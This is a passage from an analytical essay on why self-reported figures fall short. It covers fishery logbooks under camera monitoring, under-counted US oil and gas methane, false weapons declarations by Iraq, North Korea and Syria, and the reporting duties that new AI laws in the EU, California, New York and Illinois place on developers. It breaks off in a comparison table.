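The small change in target fish kept was not statistically significant, as one would expect if captains had already been reporting those fish honestly, because a separate record verified them at landing. Nobody on shore could count what was thrown back. Once cameras were recording, reported discards of target fish about doubled, and reported contacts with seabirds rose ninefold, from roughly one per 1.7 million hooks to one per 185,000. Danish tax returns showed the same split between wages and cash earnings.

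The ninefold rise is a rough figure because such contacts are rare and the margin of error is wide. Emery and colleagues also had no comparison group of similar boats without cameras, so they can't rule out that more birds, turtles and unwanted fish were around in those two years, or that some captains changed the way they fished. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because so many different species, especially slow-breeding ones such as turtles, were unlikely to become more common at the same time, and landings of target fish had stayed steady. Earlier studies had also found that captains left things out. In an Australian sardine fishery, logbooks contained only 3.6% of the cases in which observers saw nets encircle dolphins.

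Evidence from a second fishery supports their reading. Boats there use gillnets to catch gummy shark, and the authority had told the industry that it wanted the cameras mainly to improve reports on dolphins and sea lions. Reported contacts with dolphins rose from 0.0002 to 0.0022 per 1,000 metres of net, and contacts with seals and sea lions rose about as steeply. Six months after the cameras arrived, managers told captains that they would tolerate incomplete records of discarded fish. Reported discards of non-target species did not change significantly. A sudden abundance of dolphins could explain the rise in dolphin contacts, but it would then be a coincidence that reports increased just where the authority had asked for better ones. The lack of change in reported discards may also be partly due to a delay in issuing new logbooks, since captains had to record discards only by weight for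 the first ten months.

Cameras alone may do little to improve reporting. In a pilot project in Palau, tuna boats with cameras reported about the same catches and discards as boats without them. Captains there knew that officials would not use the footage to enforce the rules, and nobody audited their logbooks against it. The Australian authority audited logbooks against footage and gave captains feedback, though it had not yet set a standard for logbook accuracy or a general penalty for falling short. In British Columbia, a captain whose discard records are unsatisfactory can face further checks, such as a review of all the footage.

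Emery and colleagues compared logbooks with earlier logbooks, not with the footage. Their results therefore show that captains reported more, but not how much they still left out. A captain who went from recording one seabird in 20 to recording nine in 20 would produce the same ninefold rise as one who went from about one in ten to nearly all.

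## Methane from oil and gas: under-counting by method

An American oil company that under-reports its methane often doesn't know its true emissions, because the rules let it calculate them without measuring. The Soviet ministry, by contrast, knew how many whales its fleets killed and hid the number.

Methane, the main component of natural gas, escapes from wells, tanks and pipelines. Over two decades it traps about 80 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Large emitters must report it every year to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). An oil or gas facility must file if its yearly emissions have the warming effect of more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide, according to Mondaq's *EPA finalizes new greenhouse gas reporting obligations for petroleum and natural gas*.

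### How an honest report comes out too low

Operators estimate methane emissions from much of their equipment by counting the valves, pumps and tanks and multiplying each count by an emission factor, a standard figure for the average emissions from one such item. They then add emissions from events they know about, such as venting a pipe before a repair.

EPA uses a similar method to compile the national inventory, its official estimate of all US emissions, which draws partly on operators' reports. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions* describes how the agency scales up measurements of individual activities and components to the whole country. Researchers usually compare their own measurements with this inventory, so they are testing the method more than any one company's honesty.

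Suppose a company runs 1,000 well sites, each of which emits 2 kg of methane an hour in normal operation. At ten of them, a tank hatch has stuck open, and each open hatch releases another 200 kg an hour. The company emits 4,000 kg an hour, half of it through the ten hatches.

Now suppose the regulator sets its emission factor by measuring 50 sites at random. There is a 60% chance that none of the 50 has an open hatch, in which case the factor is 2 kg and the company reports 2,000 kg an hour, even though it has counted its sites correctly. If one of the 50 does have an open hatch, the factor is 6 kg and the report is 50% too high. The errors balance out on average, but any single factor is more likely to be too low than too high. If the people taking the measurements skip visibly broken equipment, the factor will always be too low.

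Even if the factor of 4 kg were a perfect average, a company with no open hatches would report as much as a company with twenty. Closing a hatch doesn't lower the reported figure, so reporting gives nobody a reason to look for open hatches. This is the failure condition in which the declarant has not looked or uses a method that under-counts, except that here the authority chose the method and the company has declared everything the rule required.

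### What measurements found

Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, tested the method on the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas. They simulated the emissions of every component on the production sites and added them up. The total was only two thirds of the emissions measured at whole sites. The researchers had no reason to under-report, so the missing third can't be due to dishonesty. Some operations release a lot of gas by design, but sites had high emissions more than ten times as often as those operations could explain. The researchers concluded that the rest came from malfunctions and other abnormal conditions.

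A year later, *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) estimated emissions for the whole country. It scaled up ground measurements from more than 400 well sites in six basins (regions with oil or gas underground) and from facilities further along the supply chain. The estimate for 2015 was 13 million tonnes of methane, plus or minus 2 million, which was about 60% more than the figure in EPA's inventory. EPA later lowered its 2015 figure, which widened the gap to 70% (*Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*).

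Aircraft can cover far more sites, which matters when a few rare leaks make up much of the total. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) used 986,238 measurements from six regions with about half of the country's onshore oil production and 29% of its gas production (New England News Collaborative, 2024). The team used simulations to account for leaks too small to see from the air. It estimated that 2.95% of the gas escaped, nearly three times EPA's figure. Between 0.05% and 1.66% of well sites caused most of the well-site emissions (Axios, *Methane emissions are triple government estimates*, 2024). These numbers come from the original paper, which the team has since corrected (*Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*).

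*Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey. Between June and October 2023, a jet flew over 12 basins at 12 km, carrying MethaneAIR, an instrument that maps methane in the air below. The researchers then used a computer model to estimate emissions on the ground from the methane and wind data. After subtracting estimates for farms, landfills and coal mines, they estimated that oil and gas emitted 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, about five times EPA's figure for the same areas.

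| Survey | Area | Gas lost, as measured | Gas lost, according to EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | Whole country, scaled up from samples | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Sherwin and colleagues | Six regions | 2.95% | 1.01% |
| MacKay and colleagues | 12 basins with 70% of onshore oil and gas production | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The 2018 figure of 60% covers the whole country, while the factor of five applies only to the areas that MacKay and colleagues measured, so the difference does not show that the national under-count has grown. EPA places 1.6 million tonnes of its onshore total in those areas and the other 6.1 million in the rest of the country, which produces only 30% of the oil and gas. If EPA is right about the rest of the country, the national total is about 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the official one. If the rest of the country loses gas at the 1.6% rate measured in the 12 basins,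 the total is about 10.6 million tonnes, or 1.4 times the official one. Both estimates are rough, partly because EPA's numbers are for 2020, but the 2018 result falls between them.

EPA's inventory therefore seems even less accurate about where methane is emitted than about the total. MacKay and colleagues suspect that its emission factors don't suit every basin. For example, a national average per well assigns far more methane to an old field with thousands of small wells than to a field with a few very productive ones.

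The price of gas is another reason to think that many companies don't know about their largest leaks. Sherwin and colleagues counted over 6 million tons of emissions a year, and the lost gas was worth about $1 billion, or roughly $160 a ton. At that price, one of the open hatches in the example wastes nearly $800 a day, and a company that knew about it would usually want to close it. But saving $800 a day per hatch may not be enough to make a company search a thousand sites to find ten open hatches.

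A national methane total can be around a third too low without anyone lying. The same risk exists whenever declarants can meet a reporting duty by using a formula, including a duty to estimate training compute.

### Snapshots, scaling up and regional differences

The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, has argued that EPA's efforts to close the gap could make companies over-report their emissions. It objected to "flawed methodologies" in the agency's proposed reporting rule, according to Mondaq's *New EPA Rules For Methane Emissions Reporting*. The surveys behind those efforts also have weaknesses.

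An aerial survey measures emissions only during the flight. MethaneAIR spends about two hours over an area, and three of the 12 basins had only one flight. Such brief sampling matters much more for estimating a single site's emissions than a region's. If each of 1,000 sites leaks badly 1% of the time, an aircraft will find about ten large leaks on any given day. The following week, different sites will be leaking, but the regional total will be about the same.

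That reasoning fails if leaks are more common at the hours when aircraft fly. Crews do much of their maintenance by day, and according to The Durango Herald, Sherwin acknowledged that emissions could be lower at night, when his team had no measurements. MacKay and colleagues found that most of their flights agreed well with other estimates from the ground, the air and space, some of which used a year or more of data. Flying at a time of unusually high emissions by chance therefore can't explain the gap. Whether emissions are lower at night is harder to settle, because the satellites in the comparison also need sunlight.

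Scaling up from a small sample is risky for the same reason that emission factors are. If 1% of sites cause half of the emissions, a sample of 400 sites will include about four of them, and two more or two fewer would change the total by a quarter. Alvarez and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their results against aircraft observations over areas with about 30% of US gas production. The later surveys covered much more of the industry directly, but an aircraft over a whole basin also picks up methane from cattle and landfills. In the Barnett, these sources made up about 43% of the total, and the estimate for oil and gas is uncertain by 60% either way. For all 12 basins together, the uncertainty is 16%.

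The industry's best argument is that regions differ, so a company in a low-emission basin can fairly object to having a national average applied to it. Sherwin and colleagues' estimates for the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado they surveyed were on par with EPA's or lower, according to Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher*. MacKay and colleagues found more methane than EPA in every basin, but their oil and gas estimates ranged from 1.3 times EPA's in the Barnett to 7.9 times in the Greater Green River basin. Loss rates ranged from 0.9% in the Appalachian basin to 7.9% in Colorado's Piceance basin.

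Comparing loss rates between basins can mislead. *Methane by the Numbers* (Johnson, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual rate attributes all the methane to gas production, which makes a basin that mostly produces oil look worse than it is. This doesn't affect the gap between measured and official figures for the same basin, since both are shares of the same gas production.

Many of these researchers also had a stake in the subject. Scientists at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, led the 2018 study, and MacKay works there. But Sherwin did his research at Stanford, and his team also found a large gap.

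### Rules that ask for measurement

In 2022 Congress told EPA to base methane reports on empirical data. The agency revised the reporting rule in 2024 and conceded in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final Rule to Cut Methane Emissions* (2024) that actual emissions were much greater than companies had reported.

The new rule updates the calculation methods and requires direct monitoring of some important sources. It also makes companies allow for leaks that their own inspections miss, much as the IRS adds an estimate for what its auditors miss. A fact sheet by EPA (2024) explains that companies must report any abnormal release of at least 100 kg of methane an hour, and may use aircraft or satellite data to estimate its size. If nobody knows when the release began, the company must assume that it lasted 91 days, according to Mondaq's *Greenhouse Gas Emission Reporting For Petroleum And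 Natural Gas Industry Overhauled*, so a leak of 100 kg an hour would add 218 tonnes to the report. Ignorance kept the reported figure low under the old method but can now raise it, and a company that checks its sites every week can prove that a leak was short.

EPA planned to find these releases through its Super-Emitter Program, in which approved third parties use their own sensors to detect very large leaks and report them to EPA. EPA then notifies the company, which has to account for the leak in its own report. These third-party reports are like those that tax agencies receive, but they cover only the largest leaks. EPA generally did not let companies use remote sensing for the rest of their emissions. Some researchers attribute most of the methane in every basin they studied to facilities that release less than 100 kg an hour, so better reports on the largest leaks would close only part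 of the gap.

Congress also attached a fee to reported emissions above certain limits. The fee gave companies a reason to emit less, but also a reason to report less. They had little reason to under-report when they paid nothing on the emissions they reported.

The European Union's methane regulation, also from 2024, relies more on measurement. Producers in the EU must measure individual sources and compare the sum with a measurement of the whole site, and independent verifiers check their reports. A site measurement would reveal the open hatch that a count of equipment misses. Importers will have to show that foreign producers meet comparable standards. Canada has begun to use atmospheric measurements in its official inventory, which does not require companies to admit under-reporting. According to MacKay and colleagues, this has greatly narrowed the gap there.

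### The American programme since 2025

In September 2025 EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most industries and to suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until reporting year 2034 (*Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, 2025). The agency argued that it did not need the data because it was not using them for its own rules, but other federal bodies, states and companies do use them (Jenks and Dewey, *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, 2025). Congress had already postponed the methane fee, which will now apply only to emissions from 2034 onwards (Lucus, *EPA proposes to remove GHG reporting requirements for most facilities*, 2025).

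Some businesses asked EPA to keep at least part of the programme. One reason they gave was that they need such reports to comply with foreign law, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026).

In October 2026 EPA also proposed to end the Super-Emitter Program, whose start it had delayed until January 2027. It now believes its other rules should prevent most very large leaks and that parts of the programme lack a legal basis. National Law Review's *EPA's Second OOOOb/c Proposal* (2026) notes that EPA might weaken some of those other rules in the same proposal. The public can comment until 16 December.

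EPA had not finalized the September 2025 proposal by November 2026, so the duty to report remains in force. But the agency has twice postponed the deadline for 2025 emissions, now 10 March 2027, and EDF and another environmental group have sued over the second delay. EPA said that its electronic reporting system was not ready, and it has lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements* (2026). Colorado made its own forms so that companies there could report on time. The improved methods apply from reporting year 2025, so EPA does not yet have the national reports that would show how much of the gap these methods close.

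## Weapons declarations by Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Unlike many oil companies with methane leaks, a government with a secret weapons programme knows roughly what it has, and an honest declaration would mean losing the weapons. Iraq, North Korea and Syria all gave international inspectors false or incomplete lists. The United States and its allies later overestimated Iraq's weapons, partly because Iraq had lied about them so often, and in 2003 they invaded to remove weapons it no longer had.

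### Safeguards before 1991

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and they accept safeguards by the IAEA. Each state gives the agency an initial report on its nuclear material. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the operator's books. For each plant they calculate

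material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 102 kg, the missing 8 kg is about what the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a bomb. A gap of a few grams is probably measurement error. This comparison is a good test of the plant's records, but material that was never recorded doesn't affect the result.

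Under a standard agreement, the agency has the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material, as UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains. Routine visits went to agreed points in declared plants, but the agency could also ask for a "special inspection" of other places. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a paper on the standard agreement, quotes former inspectors who believed that they could examine only what Iraq had declared, although the agreement gave the agency wider rights.

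A gap in the rules also let a state lawfully leave a half-built plant off its list, because the state had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

Iraq ran part of its covert bomb programme close to the research sites that inspectors were visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

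### Iraq from 1991 to 1995

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Inspectors could go anywhere in the country, and sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq had disarmed. Iraq still hid large parts of its programmes for more than four years.

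Iraq's second nuclear declaration, that same April, was fairly accurate about the peaceful facilities the IAEA already knew about. It left out Tarmiya and Sharqat, which Iraq had designed to enrich uranium; Jesira, which was to supply them with material; and Atheer, where Iraq planned to develop the bomb.

| Subject | Iraq's early position | What Iraq later admitted | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | No such plants | A large secret programme | July 1991 |
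| Atheer | A centre for producing materials | Also built for work on the bomb | October 1991 |
| Biological weapons | No offensive programme | Production of anthrax and botulinum toxin | July 1995 |
| Biological munitions | None | Filled bombs and missile warheads | After August 1995 |
| Crash nuclear programme | Not mentioned | Begun soon after the invasion of Kuwait | August 1995 |

Inspectors forced the first two admissions. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying off enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, and in September they seized documents on bomb design. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates the admission about Atheer to 21 October. Until then Iraq had presented Atheer as a materials laboratory, which was partly true because a bomb laboratory also produces materials. This is an example of the third failure condition, in which the declarant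 decides what falls under the definition.

Biological weapons were harder to find because an anthrax plant uses mostly the same equipment and materials as a vaccine factory. UNSCOM made progress through third-party records from foreign suppliers, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq couldn't explain where the media had gone, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had used at least some of them for weapons. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

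In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government had to assume that he would talk. It invited the inspectors to Baghdad at once, and on 20 August they collected a large store of documents at the Haidar Farm outside the city. UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that without Iraq's new admissions, the same work would have taken long rounds of inspections and enquiries with foreign suppliers. Under the deterrence rule, confessing first had become the better choice for Iraq because the chance of detection had suddenly risen to nearly one.

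UNSCOM (1995) acknowledged in its October report that the new material contradicted many of Iraq's earlier declarations and forced inspectors to revise some of their own findings. Rolf Ekeus, who led the commission, reported that Iraq had deployed bombs and long-range missile warheads filled with biological agents (*Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*). Iraq also told a visiting IAEA team about a 1990 plan to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but by then Iraq might have made substantial progress toward the bomb.

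The Financial Times' *Hidden horror of Saddam's germ arsenal* (1998) listed 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 8,400 litres of anthrax among the weapons that inspectors had "detected and destroyed". These were essentially the amounts that Iraq said it had produced, but Iraq also said it had destroyed them itself in 1991, with no inspectors present.

Iraq blamed Kamel for the concealment. In 1998 Amir Al-Saadi, a presidential adviser, wrote that the government had learned only from Kamel's defection that he and others had been keeping documents and materials (Al-Saadi (1998)). Kamel was dead by then, which made the story convenient, and it is hard to believe that one minister could have hidden so much from Saddam Hussein for four years.

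### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May 1992, after its safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, claiming that this was all it had and that it had extracted it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors sampled both the plutonium that North Korea had separated at the Radiochemical Laboratory and the radioactive waste there. Plutonium has several isotopes, or forms of different weight, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. If the product and waste came from the same batch of fuel, the plutonium in both should have the same proportions. The IAEA told its members that the proportions didn't match, so there had to be plutonium that North Korea had not declared.

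Samples can also reveal when somebody separated the plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then begins to build up again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms per remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation in years is about

14.3 × log₂(1 + R).

An R of 0.05 means the separation took place about one year ago, 0.10 about two years, and 0.16 about three. Clean samples from a single campaign should all give roughly the same date. According to a UN account of the dispute, the agency's analyses showed several campaigns instead of one.

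This method worked because North Korea could choose which samples to offer but couldn't change what was in them. North Korea may also have underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from a few particles. The results showed that the declaration was false, but not by how much, because samples give ages and proportions, while the total depends on how much fuel went through the plant. Inspectors could not tell whether the missing plutonium came to a few grams, which might be left over from a laboratory trial, or several kilograms, which would be enough for a bomb.

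Discrepancies do not always mean that a state has lied. The IAEA pointed out that many states make mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up. In North Korea's case, it cleared up the minor discrepancies but not the major ones. In February 1993 the agency invoked its right to a special inspection because it needed more information and access to more sites to learn how much fuel North Korea had reprocessed (IAEA). North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactors but postponed the full accounting, which never took place. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

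The first two failure conditions held from the start, because only North Korea knew the history of its plant and an honest declaration would have meant giving up material for a weapon. The sampling overcame the first condition. The fifth remained, because the agency could prove that something was missing but could not force the state to grant access.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's governing bodies confirmed that inspectors had to verify the absence of undeclared material as well as the declared stock, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. They also closed the 180-day gap by requiring states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Inspectors still lacked some of the legal powers they needed, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol,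 a model for a second, voluntary agreement with each state.

The protocol also requires states to declare uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, factories that make specialised parts such as centrifuge components, and exports of certain equipment. Inspectors can then compare one state's declared exports with another's declared plants, and ask a country that has bought centrifuge parts but reports no centrifuges to explain the discrepancy.

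Inspectors also get access to more places. They can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes two hours', and can go to other locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. The state may shield trade secrets, for example by covering a control panel, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

The third addition is environmental sampling away from the declared material. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for uranium or plutonium particles too small to see. Enriching uranium spreads these particles, and they are hard to clean up completely. A wipe from a supposed textile factory can therefore show that somebody has enriched uranium there, but inspectors first need a reason to visit.

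The agency tries to judge the state as a whole from all this, using the comparisons of trade records, research papers and tips that Hooper described. If it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities, it concludes that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It draws this "broader conclusion" only for states with an Additional Protocol in force, and so far for only about half of those. For states with just the older agreement, its conclusion covers only the material they declared.

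The broader conclusion is that the searches would probably have found something. This is a judgement, not a count or the result of a formula. The conclusion's main weakness is that the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to sign it.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, verified that all of them had been destroyed.

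But the list was incomplete. By September 2021, Syria had amended it 17 times after investigators made new discoveries, and another 20 issues were still open (Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021)). An amendment can be an honest correction, but if a state adds little beyond what inspectors have already found, its list reflects the inspectors' skill and is weak evidence of what remains undeclared.

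More direct evidence of under-reporting came in March 2017, when attackers used chemical weapons in northern Syria after the declared stockpile had left the country. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the attacks. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in 2021 member states suspended some of its rights.

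Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors let the inspectors in. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, and the inspectors had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. They had visited more than 20 and thought that at least four should have been declared. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. Of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised since 2014, only seven were resolved.

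That month, a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta (UN News, *Syria*). In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that had not been filled with chemicals (ThePrint). In early November the inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

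Nobody can yet put a percentage on Assad's under-reporting. The finds so far look small next to 1,300 tonnes, but inspectors started with the sites they considered most important, so four sites out of 20 can't be extrapolated to 20 out of 100. A percentage is also a poor measure here, because even an undeclared 1% of a large sarin stockpile could still kill a great many people.

Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. Syria's new government does have a reason to blame its predecessor, and it regained its suspended rights in July. The laboratory results and the old government's own papers are therefore better evidence than the new government's statements.

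The old government kept the facts to itself and had a lot to lose by disclosing them, including evidence of its part in the attacks. Although the new government has little to lose, it doesn't know everything it inherited. Its foreign minister has described land mines, damaged sites and records that Assad's officials hid or destroyed (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria is also investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after they were reported to the OPCW. The new government's incomplete knowledge is an example of the fourth failure condition, even though it seems willing to tell the truth.

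The fifth may soon return. In November the OPCW lacked a quarter of its $91 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. Its director-general planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned only in November 2002. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it claimed to have no banned weapons left. Few governments believed the claim, but this time it was essentially true.

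The case against Iraq relied heavily on the inference that it still had any anthrax or nerve gas it had made and could not prove it had destroyed. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq might have made some 25,000 litres of anthrax, about three times what it had declared, and had not accounted for any of it.

This is the safeguards calculation with most of the numbers missing. UNSCOM (1999) had already warned that it could not draw up a material balance for biological weapons, because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. A difference between two poor estimates does not show that a stockpile exists. Hans Blix, who led the new inspections, made the same point in February 2003 about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that Iraq couldn't account for. He said nobody should jump to the conclusion that it existed, though nobody could rule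 it out either.

Iraq could not prove what it had destroyed because in 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had failed to declare, without inspectors and with few records. Its later account of the destruction was unreliable. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* notes that Iraq had not destroyed certain missile warheads when or where it claimed, and on that basis raises the possibility that it still had dried anthrax. The first lesson that SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, draws from past disarmament is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it.

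Kamel's defection became a standard example of how inspectors could miss things. But UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records that he also told inspectors in Amman on 22 August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Kamel too had reasons to distort the truth, and people probably trusted this claim less because Iraq's government agreed with it.

After the invasion, an American-led team searched for more than a year and found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Troops later found thousands of chemical shells, all from before 1991 and many leaking or corroded. So even the 2002 declaration was incomplete, but the shells were left over from a programme that had ended long before, not part of the active arsenal Powell had described.

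A declarant's history of lying is a good reason to give its word no weight, but it isn't evidence that the opposite of what it says is true. Iraq would have denied having weapons in 2002 whether it had them or not, so the denial shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that intelligence analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, when they should have looked for proof that it did.

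Inspectors can draw some conclusions from a gap in the accounts. In 1995 UNSCOM inferred a weapons programme from missing growth media, and Iraq soon admitted to it. Large imports with no civilian explanation are decent evidence of a past programme, but much weaker evidence of what remained in 2003, since anthrax can decay or be poured away. In Syria, the OPCW claimed only that the declaration could not be considered complete. It had samples and chemical attacks to support this, and it didn't need to estimate how many tonnes were missing.

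### What a clean inspection can show

Inspectors who find nothing have learned something, and how much depends on how likely they were to find a weapon if there was one. Let π be the probability of hidden weapons before the inspection and d the chance that the inspection would find them. After a clean inspection the probability is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

Suppose an analyst is initially 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and each inspection has a 50% chance of finding them if they exist. One clean inspection lowers the analyst's probability to 82%, and five lower it to 22%. This assumes that the inspections are independent, so five visits to the same empty warehouse would lower it little more than one visit would.

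If d is zero, the probability stays at 90% however many inspections come back clean. An analyst who treats every empty site as proof of how well Iraq hides things is assuming that d is zero. A state's record of concealment is a reason to choose a lower d, because the state has had practice, but d can't be zero for a team that has caught it before.

The value of d also depends on what inspectors are looking for. Enriching uranium takes large buildings, unusual equipment and often a lot of electricity, and it leaves particles behind, but a few barrels of anthrax fit in a garage. On 7 March 2003, after about three months of inspections, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported finding no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix couldn't be as definite about chemical and biological weapons, and kept asking for more time.

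In 1997 Iraq went 23 days without IAEA inspectors. After they returned and carried out more than 40 inspections, the agency called it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had done anything forbidden in the meantime (UN (1997)). That strong finding covered only a short period, and the inspectors had good records from before and after it. For the country as a whole, IAEA (1998) acknowledged that some uncertainty remained even after seven years of work, and no inspection could satisfy a government that insists on removing all of it.

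## AI reporting laws and their early enforcement

Regulators who receive reports from AI developers have much narrower rights than the inspectors in Iraq, who could go anywhere in the country. As of December 2026, none of these regulators has held those rights for a full year.

Four laws require developers to report on their largest AI models: the European Union's AI Act and one law each in California, New York and Illinois. The laws identify these models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The reporting threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Compute is a rough indicator of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

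### Who must report what

The AI Act applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

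The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this second group. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice must include enough information to show that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

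California's Senate Bill No. 53 (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, and it puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and gives the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The report does not have to include the training compute.

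Because companies often use a new model internally before they release it, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. They only have to tell the office in writing to choose another "reasonable schedule". All frontier developers must report within 15 days any "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly.

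New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 bring it close to SB 53, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will need the agreement of the state's Department of Financial Services to depart from the three-monthly schedule. Large developers must also register with the department, which will publish a list of them, and must pay for the office that supervises them. The registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not individual models.

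Of the four laws, only the Illinois act requires a regular outside check. Under the act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, National Law Review reports. The auditor checks whether the company substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The company must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted audit report, and send both to the state. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars auditors with financial conflicts of interest, though the audit fee itself presumably doesn't count as one.

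| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
| Notice that a model has crossed the threshold | Within two weeks | None | None, but the company registers | None, but the company registers |
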